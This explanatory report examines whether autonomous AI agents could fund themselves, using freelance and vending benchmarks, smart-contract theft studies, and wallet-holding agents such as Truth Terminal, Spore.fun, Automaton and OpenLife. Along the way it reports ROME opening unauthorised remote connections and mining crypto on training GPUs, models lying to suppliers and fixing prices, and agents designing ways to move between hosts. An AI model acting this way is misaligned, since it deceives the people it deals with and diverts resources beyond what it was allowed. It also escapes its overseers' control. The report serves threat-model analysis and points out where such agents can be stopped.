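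Hu and Rong suggest that several parties acting together could control such agents even if none could alone, and that an agent's need for money gives people leverage over it. One participant in the interview study said more bluntly that most of today's agents collapse when somebody cuts off their data feeds or their access to outside services. A sealed agent still has to buy those services and keep paying every host that runs a copy of it.

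## Whether an agent can earn what it costs to run

An agent with savings can pay its hosts and suppliers for a while, but to continue without a sponsor it has to earn the money back. Qu and colleagues state this as a break-even condition:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Expected revenue is what the agent would earn on average over a chosen period, such as a week. The costs cover the same period:

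- Inference: the model's output, whether the agent buys tokens or rents GPUs for its own copy of the weights.
- Tools: outside services that the agent uses in its work, such as an image generator.
- Cloud: the server and storage for its framework and files.
- Transactions: the fees for sending cryptocurrency.
- Retries: the money that goes on failed attempts.

An agent only needs to break even to keep running indefinitely, although a run of bad luck could still bankrupt it. Qu and colleagues complain that benchmarks rarely measure revenue and running costs together, so judging whether an agent breaks even usually means estimating one of the two.

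### Freelance jobs

Suppose a job pays $200 and clients accept 2.5% of the agent's attempts. The average attempt then brings in 200 × 0.025 = $5, so the agent has to spend less than $5 per attempt to make a profit. An agent that spent $30 per attempt would need about 40 attempts to get one job accepted, and would spend $1,200 to earn $200.

These numbers come from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether AI agents can do real freelance work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including 3D models, videos, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the average price to $632.60. Reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. In 2025, the best agent,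 Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached a success rate of 15.8% by July 2026. The table shows what the average attempt would earn at each success rate and the testers' limit on each agent's spending per project.

| Agent | Projects accepted | Income per attempt at $200 | Income per attempt at $632.60 | Spending cap |
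|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $5.00 | $15.82 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $12.50 | $39.54 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $16.66 | $52.70 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $31.60 | $99.95 | $150 |

At the median price, all four agents would lose money if they spent up to their caps. Fable 5 succeeded more than six times as often as Manus, but its cap was five times as high, so its advantage in expected revenue per dollar spent would be much smaller. To break even when spending $150 on each $200 job, it would need clients to accept 75% of its work.

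With the average price instead, Opus 4.8 would come out $2.70 ahead per attempt, provided it was as good at expensive projects as at cheap ones. Actual spending was also probably below the newer caps, because the testers set them high enough that agents would not reach them on too many projects. The best agents may therefore be fairly close to breaking even on this kind of work, which was not true in 2025.

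Some of the improvement came from the Center for AI Safety giving the newer agents up to 24 hours per project, a GPU when they needed one, and a second agent that criticised their drafts. The Decoder reports that Fable 5's early, provisional score of 16.1% covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers could finish.

A rogue agent on open weights would probably do worse, since none of the models in Scale Labs' ranking has open weights. It would also have to find its own customers. The index leaves out projects that require direct contact with a client, and Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, caution that its tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. If an agent spent 50 cents on each proposal and won one job in 20, it would spend an average of $10 on proposals for each job it won.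 A platform that verified its freelancers, or paid only into bank accounts, would turn away an agent that had only a cryptocurrency wallet.

An agent could improve its odds by choosing its jobs. Scale Labs found that the early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. The Center for AI Safety found no tendency for agents to fail more often on projects that took people longer, and notes that current models finish in minutes some work that would take a person hours. If an agent took only $40 sound-editing jobs, spent $4 on each and got 60% accepted, it would average $20 in profit per attempt, even if it failed at every other kind of work.

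To choose well, however, an agent has to know when its work is good enough. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a leading AI agent and found that it approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers approved 6.25%. An agent that relied on this judge would expect to earn an average of $35.80 per attempt at projects paying $200, but would actually earn $12.50. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model itself was malformed, which a client would notice on opening the file.

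An agent with small savings can go broke even if its work is profitable on average. Suppose it starts with $200, spends $20 on each attempt at a job, and is paid $200 for each attempt that is accepted, which happens 15.8% of the time. It gains $11.60 per attempt on average, but there is an 18% chance that its first ten attempts all fail and leave it with nothing. If it starts with $400, the chance of going broke before the first payment falls to 3%.

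How long each payment lasts depends on the model. One accepted $200 job would pay for about eight days of running MiniMax M2.5 at its reported cost of a dollar an hour. It would pay for a day and a half of running an agent that used $130 of tokens a day, or a little over five hours of renting 16 H100s at $2.35 an hour each.

### Running a shop

Running a business tests whether an agent can handle money over a long period, which separate freelance projects do not. Epoch AI describes Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them dishonest. It also has to deal with late deliveries and refund demands. The score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

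Models have made far less. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with an average balance of $11,182 when competing against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and beat both. That is about $31 a day over the simulated year, which would pay for an agent that cost a dollar an hour but not for one that used $130 of tokens a day.

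It is unclear whether the final balances in these simulations account for running costs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unofficial summary, reports that a run uses 60 to 100 million output tokens and that the model is told it will be charged $100 per million. If the simulation deducts that charge, $6,000 to $10,000 has already been taken out of the final balance, and an agent with a cheaper model could keep much more. If it doesn't, the balance overstates the agent's profit.

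Real shops have been harder for agents to run. In 2025, Anthropic let a version of its Claude model, called Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and the shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what they cost.

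Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in a second phase, newer models and better tools largely eliminated loss-making weeks. Making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, was among the most effective changes. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", which would add to the running costs of an agent that paid for its own tokens.

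People still did much of the work. They delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and corrected the agents' bad decisions, including an onion contract that would have broken US law. Claudius had no access to a payment interface and had to check with a person before buying anything. A rogue agent would have to hire people for such tasks or choose a business that did not involve those tasks. Anthropic reports the shop's margins but does not compare them with the cost of running the models.

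Customers who try to cheat an agent can quickly empty its account. Futurism describes a test in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where the agent started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses at more than $1,000 and attributes them to users who manipulated the AI into giving away stock. These users were reporters and office workers testing a machine for fun, whereas an agent with a crypto wallet would attract people who wanted its money, and it could not reverse a payment.

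Sales figures can make such businesses look more profitable than they are. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of more than $14,000 from seven real vending machines, or about $2,000 per machine before subtracting the cost of the goods, the models and the fees that Andon Labs could charge for restocking.

### Trading and survivorship

A trading agent doesn't need clients or have to deliver anything. Qu and colleagues cite research on models that trade shares and cryptocurrency, and tools for agents on Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. These tools let agents place trades, but that doesn't mean the trades make money after costs.

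Reports of successful trading agents are weak evidence because people hear about the winners and not the losers (survivorship bias). Suppose 1,000 people each give an agent $100, and every agent makes ten even-money bets with no skill, staking everything each time. On average, about one agent will win all ten bets and have $102,400. Its owner has a success to post about, but the other agents have lost everything, and the group as a whole has roughly broken even before paying for model tokens. Truth Terminal's income is weak evidence for the same reason, since one famous agent's success doesn't reveal how many obscure agents failed.

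For a convincing test, researchers would have to choose the agents in advance, follow all of them, including those that went broke, and subtract fees and running costs. Public ledgers could help because they keep a record of losing wallets. But Hodge had difficulty telling agents from ordinary scripts, and the same problem would make it hard to know which losing wallets to count. Tests on past prices have another weakness, because the model's training data may describe the events it is supposed to predict.

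Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post in which a developer reported that an agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents per post. If the agent cost a dollar an hour to run, it would have spent $168 that week and kept only $32. The earnings are self-reported, and there is no evidence that they continued.

### Why crime might pay better

Fraud and theft suit an agent with a low success rate. An agent that freelances needs clients to accept its work, and bad work damages its reputation. An agent that commits fraud can approach thousands of people and needs only a few to pay, because each failed attempt loses it little more than the cost of the tokens. An agent that steals also doesn't have to compete on price. But victims and investigators have a reason to look for an agent that commits crimes, while one that sells a bad translation usually faces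 only a complaint.

Tests in simulated businesses weakly suggest that dishonesty can help an agent earn money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer, and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no such deception from Opus 4.8, which earned less than its predecessors. Honesty may not explain the lower earnings, because Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a separate Andon Labs test.

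In a December 2025 study, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes at Anthropic and the training organisation MATS, measured how much AI agents could steal from faulty smart contracts and compared it with the cost of the attempts. They ran every attack in a simulator, so nobody lost any money.

Researchers tested ten models on 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models broke into 207 of them and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Some models could have learned about these thefts in training, so the researchers separately examined thefts that happened after each model's training data ended. Three models took up to $4.6 million from those contracts, but 92% of the value came from two flaws. Neither total measures profit, because the researchers already knew that every contract had a flaw. A real thief would have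 to pay to search many sound contracts for each faulty one.

For their second experiment, Xiao and colleagues chose 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5 searched all of them once and found two that it could exploit:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of searching one contract | $1.22 |
| Cost of the whole search | $3,476 |
| Simulated proceeds from both flaws | $3,694 |
| Net profit | $218 |
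| Net profit per flaw | $109 |

The profit was only about 6% of the cost, and missing either flaw would have turned it into a loss. In reality, the agent might have collected nothing. Someone independently rescued the money one flaw had exposed and returned it to its owners. A real attacker exploited the other flaw four days after GPT-5 found it, taking about $1,000. The benchmark's simulator also gave each agent a million units of the blockchain's own currency, far more than a small rogue agent would have.

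Xiao and colleagues expect theft to become more profitable. They regard their search cost as a rough upper limit, because a thief could skip contracts unlikely to have flaws. The number of tokens needed for a successful attack also fell by about 22% with each generation of Claude models. If the whole search had cost 22% less, the profit would have risen from $218 to about $983. However, developers can run the same search on their own contracts before publishing them, and they need to check only one contract, while a thief has to check thousands.

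This is evidence that crime can cover an agent's costs, but not that it provides a steady income. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount stolen depended mainly on how much money the contract held at the time. An agent with enough savings could search at a loss for months and then recover its losses in one theft.

### ROME and the rent on a mining GPU

An agent can also steal computing power instead of stealing money to pay for it. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper in which a research team affiliated with Alibaba introduced a model called ROME, describes the case that Axios reported. The team was training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and the behaviour that scores well is strengthened. The tasks involved using tools and running code inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems.

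Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs.

The researchers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They also found in the logs that the agent had started the relevant actions itself. In one case, it had opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. It had also diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining. Neither action was requested in its tasks or needed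 to complete them.

The team interprets these actions as "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use during reinforcement learning, but reports no experiment that tested why the agent began mining. They also don't report how much it mined, identify a wallet that received the coins or describe any attempt to spend them. ROME is good evidence that an agent can divert computing power without instructions, but it did not fund itself. The team responded by creating training examples in which ordinary tasks contained security traps and the agent chose a safe course of action.

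Mining would be a poor way for an agent to pay for rented GPUs. Miners do calculations that help maintain a blockchain and receive new coins in return. A GPU's owner could mine with it instead of renting it out, and the electricity would cost about the same, so the owner has little reason to charge less than a tenant could earn by mining. An agent might still profit briefly if a coin's price jumped before rents caught up, or if an owner carelessly set the rent too low.

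An H100 rented at $2.35 an hour, the March 2026 contract price, would have to mine $56.40 worth of coins a day to cover its rent. If it mined an illustrative $2 worth, anyone renting it would lose $54.40 a day, but an agent that had hijacked it would keep the full $2. An agent with 1,000 hijacked GPUs would make $2,000 a day, while their owners lost $56,400 worth of computing. Mining is therefore normally profitable only on hardware that someone else pays for, and only until that person notices the missing capacity.

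### Competition from lawful agents

A rogue agent that found profitable honest work would soon face competition. Companies can run thousands of lawful agents on the best closed models and cut prices until almost no profit remains.

Freelance markets offer some support for this objection. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA that followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. In the work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' profiles, education, job histories and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while the hourly rate became more useful. An agent without a reputation could find such a market easier to enter, but it would have to compete mainly on price.

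AI has hurt small freelance jobs most. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork saw a marked effect of AI on contracts worth $500 or less, and that entry-level postings fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026. The median project in the Remote Labor Index is worth $200, which is in this range. Clients who can get a poster or translation from a chatbot don't need to hire a person or an agent.

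Demand for AI work has grown at the same time. According to Huxiu, the number of generative AI and creative contracts on Upwork rose by 90% in a year, while average income per contract fell by 13%. These figures imply that total income from such contracts rose by about 65%. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from demand for AI work, but the finding is a reason to doubt that all margins will fall to zero. Larger projects may not help a rogue agent much, however, because Qu and colleagues identify reliability over long tasks as a central weakness of current agents.

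Agents may also try to avoid competition. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a simulated vending contest in which three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then dropped its own price to $2.14. The agreement would have protected a margin of 65 cents a bottle, but each seller could win customers by charging one cent less.

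Falling margins would not necessarily stop an agent, because it only has to break even. If competition pushed the price of a job down to the typical agent's costs, an agent with the same costs could keep running. A rogue agent's costs might be higher. It would probably have a weaker model, might pay more for hosts that accepted crypto, and could not sue a client who refused to pay. But it would have no shareholders to reward and might ignore taxes and safety rules. Competition would eliminate it only if its total costs stayed above its rivals'.

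Qu and colleagues argue that narrow or occasional profits are enough. They are responding to the view that self-sufficiency is too difficult, but their argument also partly answers the objection about competition. A large company may ignore a niche worth $50 a day that could still support an agent that costs $24 a day to run. The niche would have to stay unattractive or hard to find, because a second agent taking half the work would leave the first with only $25 a day.

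An agent that profits only intermittently can keep running if it spends very little between jobs. Suppose it has saved $300 after a good week. If it spends $24 a day, the money lasts 12.5 days. If it stops buying tokens and keeps only a small server at $4.80 a day, about the average for an Akash lease, the money lasts two months. It would still need a simple program on that server to look for work and restart the model. Qu and colleagues expect profitable opportunities to decay as platforms and competitors respond, so the agent would have to find new work before its savings ran out.

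## What agents with their own wallets have done so far

Since 2024, several teams have given agents wallets and left them to raise or earn money. Publicity for these projects often credits the agent with things that people did. How independent an agent was depends partly on who held its keys, where its model ran, who supplied its money and who could have stopped it.

### Truth Terminal: rich on paper

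Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher, built Truth Terminal on Llama 70B, an open model from Meta. According to CIP's interview with him, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he trained it further on about 500 megabytes of conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Truth Terminal posted on X (formerly Twitter), often about "memetic fitness", the ability of ideas to spread through a culture.

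The agent's first large sum was a gift. A post quoted by Daily Dot in October 2024 said that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had sent it $50,000 in bitcoin three months earlier. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on one of Akamai's 96 GB cards, and the gift would pay for about 694 days of using that card at $72 a day.

The larger sum came from Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a meme coin, which is a token people buy because of a joke or trend rather than an underlying business. Hu and Rong (2025) write in *Spore in the Wild* that Truth Terminal issued GOAT itself, but CIP reports that cryptocurrency traders created and promoted it in response to the agent's posts. Truth Terminal received some of the tokens, and their value rose to more than a million dollars. Lazar (2024) writes in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, published on 25 October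 2024, that the agent became a millionaire on 20 October.

Some people also mistook the value of the GOAT coin, $150 million according to the post in Daily Dot, for the agent's wealth. Most of the tokens belonged to other people.

Even the million dollars was an estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens by the latest price. Many tokens trade through a liquidity pool, a smart contract that holds the token and a second currency and sets the price from the ratio between them. A common type of pool keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose the pool holds 20 million tokens and $2 million, so that each token costs 10 cents. At that price, a wallet with 10 million tokens is worth $1 million. If its owner sold them all at once, the pool would then hold 30 million tokens and $1.33 million (20 million × $2 million ÷ 30 million). The owner would receive about $667,000 before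 fees, and the price would fall to 4.4 cents.

Truth Terminal had little control over this money. IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* cites a post in which Ayrey said that he managed the agent's wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity. The same page says the chatbot generated content "without human involvement", but Ayrey told CIP that he chose among branches of the model's output and steered it towards novelty. He also claimed that Truth Terminal had created a website for GOAT and helped register its domain name, but Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website* reports that it had done neither.

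Ayrey could therefore have stopped the agent by shutting down the model or no longer publishing its posts, and X could have closed its account. Truth Terminal is still evidence that people will knowingly give money to a chatbot. But it is hard to tell how much of the appeal came from the model and how much from Ayrey's selection, and few agents could count on a famous investor.

Developers have tried to remove this kind of control. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* describes tee_hee_he, an agent that kept the credentials for its X account and Ethereum wallet sealed in a trusted execution environment (TEE). This locked people out only temporarily, because a timed release let them recover the credentials.

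### Spore.fun: agents that issue tokens and breed

Spore.fun combined sealed keys with a way of raising money. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which supplies TEE servers, launched it on 25 December 2024 as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Each agent goes through the same life cycle:

1. It launches its own token through Pump.fun, a service on the Solana blockchain, and opens an X account from inside its TEE.
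2. It posts on X to attract buyers for the token, and pays Phala for computing from its treasury.
3. If the token's valuation reaches $500,000, the agent can reproduce. Its software copies its settings with random changes, for example to how often it posts, and gives each child a wallet and a token.
4. If the token misses the target within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent shuts down and any remaining money goes to a common treasury.

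The valuation is the latest price multiplied by the maximum number of tokens that can exist. It is a poor measure of how much money the agent has, because a few buyers can raise the price used to value every token, including those that nobody is trying to sell.

People have had a part in the evolution of Phala's agents from the start, although Phala advertises them as evolving without human intervention. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) explains that holders of a parent agent's token vote on proposals for the characteristics and purpose of its children.

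Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts that the original agent made between January and April 2025, traced the agents' transactions on Solana and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants were dead and only the original was still running.

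The 13 agents that died may have been able to pay for their computing. The rules shut down any agent whose token missed the target valuation of $500,000, which is much harder to reach than the price of a server. Hu and Rong do not publish a cause of death for each agent, but they mention a "meme-coin winter", a general fall in demand that would have hurt every token at once.

#### Snipers and trolls

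The agents' wallets were public, which made their token launches easy to exploit. "Snipers", which could be people or automated traders, watched the wallets that paid for new launches. When a parent launched a child's token, snipers bought the cheap initial supply in the same block of transactions. Ordinary buyers couldn't get the opening price, and the child lost the trading money it needed. An agent that must advertise its token to survive can't easily hide the launch from snipers.

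The first defence spread the parent's money across seven possible launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least. Legitimate users complained because some had bought tokens that the agent then abandoned. A later version launched candidates at random, dropped any with suspicious early trading, and announced a token's address only once the buyers looked genuine.

Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1", but the original agent survived, so they may mean the first attempt to launch children. The developers wrote the agents' defences, although Hu and Rong compare the contest to an evolutionary arms race. They acknowledge that the developers' interventions were crucial to later generations. Without that help, the agents would probably have died out sooner.

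The patches gave the developers some control despite the TEEs. Hu and Rong also report a more direct control, a "kill switch" that could end any agent at will, but they later wrote that the developers could not terminate the agents.

Other people influenced the agents by replying to them. Each agent stored every reply in its memory, which affected what it wrote later, so trolls could repeat an insult until the agent began to use it. The TEE offered no more protection than it had in the case of "Betty's token".

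Memory may also explain why Adam and Eve diverged. They had identical code, but after about two weeks they responded differently to a developer's suggestion that the community be allowed to add traits to their children. Adam posted that he wanted no features for human interaction in his descendants, and Eve welcomed the idea. Tong then based separate rules for their lines on this difference. Adam's line would launch tokens without protection from snipers, while Eve's would accept proposals from people and reserve part of its treasury for operating costs. Hu and Rong attribute the split to the agents' different experiences. That is plausible, but language models also produce different answers by chance, and two agents are too few to show which caused the split.

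#### The agent with $114,072

Of these cases, the original agent came closest to covering its own costs. On 18 May 2025, 143 days after its token launched, its wallet held $114,072 and the token had a market value of $1.1 million. The wallet would cover more than four years of computing at an illustrative $72 a day, if its contents kept their value.

Hu and Rong report that self-funding worked as designed, but they do not publish the agent's income and computing bills side by side. The income came from an unusual source, the sale of a meme coin. Most people who buy a meme coin hope to resell it for more, whereas a client who buys a translation gets something useful. An agent can support itself this way without doing any job well, as long as buyers keep coming. However, every new agent competes with thousands of other tokens for the same speculators.

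X was another dependency. Its limit of 2,400 posts a day per account was well above the original agent's average of about 143 (17,214 posts over four months, 95% of them replies). The rules on identity and conduct mattered more. Accounts that use X's developer tools must keep a verified phone number on record, and X can suspend accounts it considers inauthentic. An agent that lost its account would lose its main way of finding buyers, though it would keep its keys and money.

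### Conway and Automaton: earn or stop

Sigil Wen's Conway, announced in February 2026, leaves an agent to find its own source of income instead of requiring it to issue a token. Its open-source agent software is called Automaton. According to TBPN Digest (2026), Wen says that an agent with a wallet and stablecoins can rent servers, publish apps, buy domain names and pay for model output without a person co-signing each step.

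Most of this technology already existed. Bankless credits OpenClaw with making it standard for agents to have a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes them at intervals, and notes that agent wallets and x402 were also available. Conway added the condition that the agent must have money to keep running. At each heartbeat, Automaton checks its balance as well as its tasks. It cuts its spending when money runs low, and the loop stops when the balance reaches zero.

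SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research* describes an agent that a person has to start through an interactive set-up on first use, which generates its wallet and configures it. The agent can then rewrite its own code, install tools and change its schedule, and the software logs every change. A successful agent can also create a child agent and fund its wallet.

Creating a child agent doesn't rescue a parent that is losing money, and it can bankrupt a profitable parent. Suppose an agent has saved $240, costs $24 a day to run and earns $30 a day from one kind of work. It gains $6 a day and can continue indefinitely. If it gives half its savings to a child that competes for the same work, each earns $15 a day but still costs $24 to run, so both run out of money in about 13 days. The child helps only if it finds customers that the parent could not serve.

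Wen's claim of independence looks weaker given the agents' reliance on suppliers. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* calls the project an open-source "body" with a closed-source "vital system". Anyone can read and copy Automaton's code, but an agent on Conway Cloud gets its server from a company that could close its account. A developer could adapt the code to other suppliers, and an agent that edits its own code might be able to do the same before losing its server.

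Updates are another possible point of control. TBPN Digest reports that the agent regularly checks GitHub, a site where developers publish code, for new versions. If agents installed these without reviewing them, whoever controlled the project's page could change how every such agent behaved, or make them all stop. An attacker who took over the page could do the same and redirect the agents' money.

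Hu and Fangting also argue that new funds can revive a bankrupt agent, which would make the balance rule less like death than it sounds. An Automaton could be revived only if the host had kept its files and some program was still running to detect the deposit. If the agent's server no longer existed, the money would stay in the wallet.

There is little evidence of how these agents fare. Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent* presents the account of an agent called Fortune Cat, which had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours (less than ten days) and paid for its server and model tokens in USDC. At a dollar an hour, an agent could run for 230 hours on a starting balance of $230 without earning anything. Nobody has independently confirmed that an agent wrote the post.

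Bankless also finds making survival the design goal somewhat concerning, given how far models have gone in tests to avoid being turned off. Such a goal could also speed up the drift towards fraud that Qu and colleagues expect in agents that must earn money.

### OpenLife: six agents with $600 each

*OpenLife*, a Japanese study by Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), tested earning more carefully. It gave six agents a starting balance of $600 and let them run until the money was gone. Their only assigned task was to persist. The published record covers about twelve weeks, to mid-June 2026, and includes some 10,500 chat messages and 70,000 turns of model output.

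The agents ran on a modified version of OpenClaw, and all but one used a closed commercial model:

| Agent | Model |
|---|---|
| sami, uro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| liv, ne | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| me | GPT-5.4 |
| nyx | Gemma 4 26B, run locally |

No model company could have cut off nyx, but the owner of the computer it ran on could have. The researchers monitored all six agents and could halt any of them.

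None of the six earned enough to continue. From 9 May, the researchers kept them running with what they called a basic income of $15 a day. At that rate, the original $600 would have lasted 40 days.

The first agent spent much of its money on waking up. The researchers had set its heartbeat to five minutes, so it woke repeatedly through the night, at a few cents each time, and went back to sleep. In a post about its first week, sami said this had used 85% of its budget. At an illustrative three cents each, the 288 wake-ups a day would cost $8.64, compared with 72 cents for waking once an hour. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

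The first sale came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for *Living AI: 20 Essays*, a book that sami had compiled from its own writing and published six days earlier. The $5, a third of one day's allowance, was the first money any OpenLife agent had earned outside a task the researchers assigned.

#### Why they earned so little

Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and the internet. Websites designed for people require phone numbers, present CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors) and block accounts that behave oddly. The researchers had to create accounts for the agents and fix failures. They write that an agent cannot obtain even a wallet on its own. That claim is too strong for cryptocurrency, because any program can generate a key pair. But sami sold its book through a payment platform, where a seller needs an account as well as a key.

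The agents were also poor at finding work. Masumori and colleagues observe that a model that can solve a problem it is given is much weaker at identifying problems worth solving for its own survival. The Remote Labor Index doesn't measure this ability, because its agents are given their projects. Stronger models might do better, and the researchers were still improving the agents' software during the test.

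OpenClaw's standard instructions told the agents not to pursue self-preservation, replication or power. In late April, the researchers deleted this clause and described the agents as "artificial life" instead of assistants. Unprompted activity then rose steeply, though other changes around the same time may also have contributed. The extra activity did not earn the agents a living. Deleting the clause showed how easily an operator can remove such a safeguard from open-source software.

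Strangers could also influence what the agents did. In an unsolicited email, a stranger offered liv an API key, and liv ran a command with it before checking whether the sender was legitimate, though no great harm followed. The agents later kept a trust rating for each contact and warned one another about a fraudulent job marketplace.

They also designed a protocol called "Escape Pod" for surviving the loss of a host. The group would have to agree that an agent's machine had failed before an encrypted copy could move elsewhere. The researchers report no attempts to get around containment, but caution that a closely supervised experiment cannot guarantee how such agents would behave outside it.

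Masumori and colleagues describe continual human help and an allowance that kept the agents running. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* later gave an inflated version of the story. It claims that the researchers gave the agents their money and walked away, that five ran out of money and shut down, and that sami survived by freelancing. When the researchers' record ended in June, sami's known income was $5, though it may have earned more later.

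### How far each agent got

There appears to be no documented case of an agent that financed itself for months without money from its makers, donors or people speculating on its own token. Spore.fun's original agent came closest, if selling a meme coin counts as earning money.

The experiments also give some evidence about who is likely to share an agent's income. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for agents that reproduce. Each copy can keep its own wallet, all copies can share one that the developer set up, or each can keep a private wallet and pay part of its surplus to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the second and third to appear early, because they reward the developer. Automaton and Spore.fun instead gave each child its own wallet, although the plan for Eve's line included a share of profits for the parent. A shared wallet would make a group of agents easier to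 stop, since the developer could withdraw all the money at once.

The table compares the cases with Qu and colleagues' four levels. "Designed for" means the software includes the feature but there is no good evidence of an agent sustaining itself with it.

| Case | 1. Tool-assisted | 2. Pays its own costs | 3. Survives by copying itself | 4. Also adapts to countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Partly; Ayrey selected its output | No; it had gifts and donated tokens, and Ayrey managed the wallet | No | No |
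| Spore.fun's original agent | Yes | Possibly, from token buyers | Partly; it had children, but they relied on Phala and the developers could end them | No; the developers wrote the defences |
| Automaton | Yes | Designed for | Designed for; it can fund children | Designed for; it can edit its own code |
| OpenLife's agents | Yes, with human help | No; they lived on an allowance | No; they designed a protocol for moving hosts | Partly; they revised their own instructions, but people made many of the changes to their software |

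## Where the money can be stopped

Fortune Cat, the Conway agent, reportedly paid for its server and model tokens in USDC. Circle, which issues USDC, could have frozen the agent's wallet at any time, whether or not the agent was earning money. Other parties handle a payment before it reaches an agent and after it leaves, and some of them can block it too.

Suppose a client buys $100 of USDC at an exchange and pays it to an agent for a translation. The agent uses it to rent a server, and the server's owner, the host, later sells the USDC for dollars.

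| Step | Who can refuse or freeze | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The client buys USDC | The exchange and the client's bank | They know the client but not what the money will buy |
| The client pays the agent | The payment intermediary, if there is one | The two sides can do without it |
| The blockchain records the payment | The validators, the computers that add new blocks | Many of them have to act together |
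| The agent holds the tokens | Circle | It needs the address and a reason to act |
| The agent moves the tokens to another blockchain | The bridge's operators | The agent may never need a bridge |
| The agent pays the host | The host, or Circle by freezing the host's wallet | The host may not know who is paying |
| The host sells the tokens for dollars | The exchange and the host's bank | They see the host's income, not each customer |

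How fast these parties act depends largely on how many people have to agree. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, studied emergency responses to thefts on blockchains. When a few people held the necessary keys, as at a stablecoin issuer, they typically contained a theft in about 30 minutes. Appointed councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days. Thefts are unusually easy to notice, however, because the victim complains, which nobody does when an agent pays its server bill.

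### How an issuer freezes tokens

A stablecoin's issuer holds special keys that let it add an address to a blacklist in the token's smart contract, which then rejects any transfer from that address. The holder can still sign payments, but they fail. *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk*, a 2026 white paper, points out that this can happen even to a business that keeps its own keys and has no money on an exchange.

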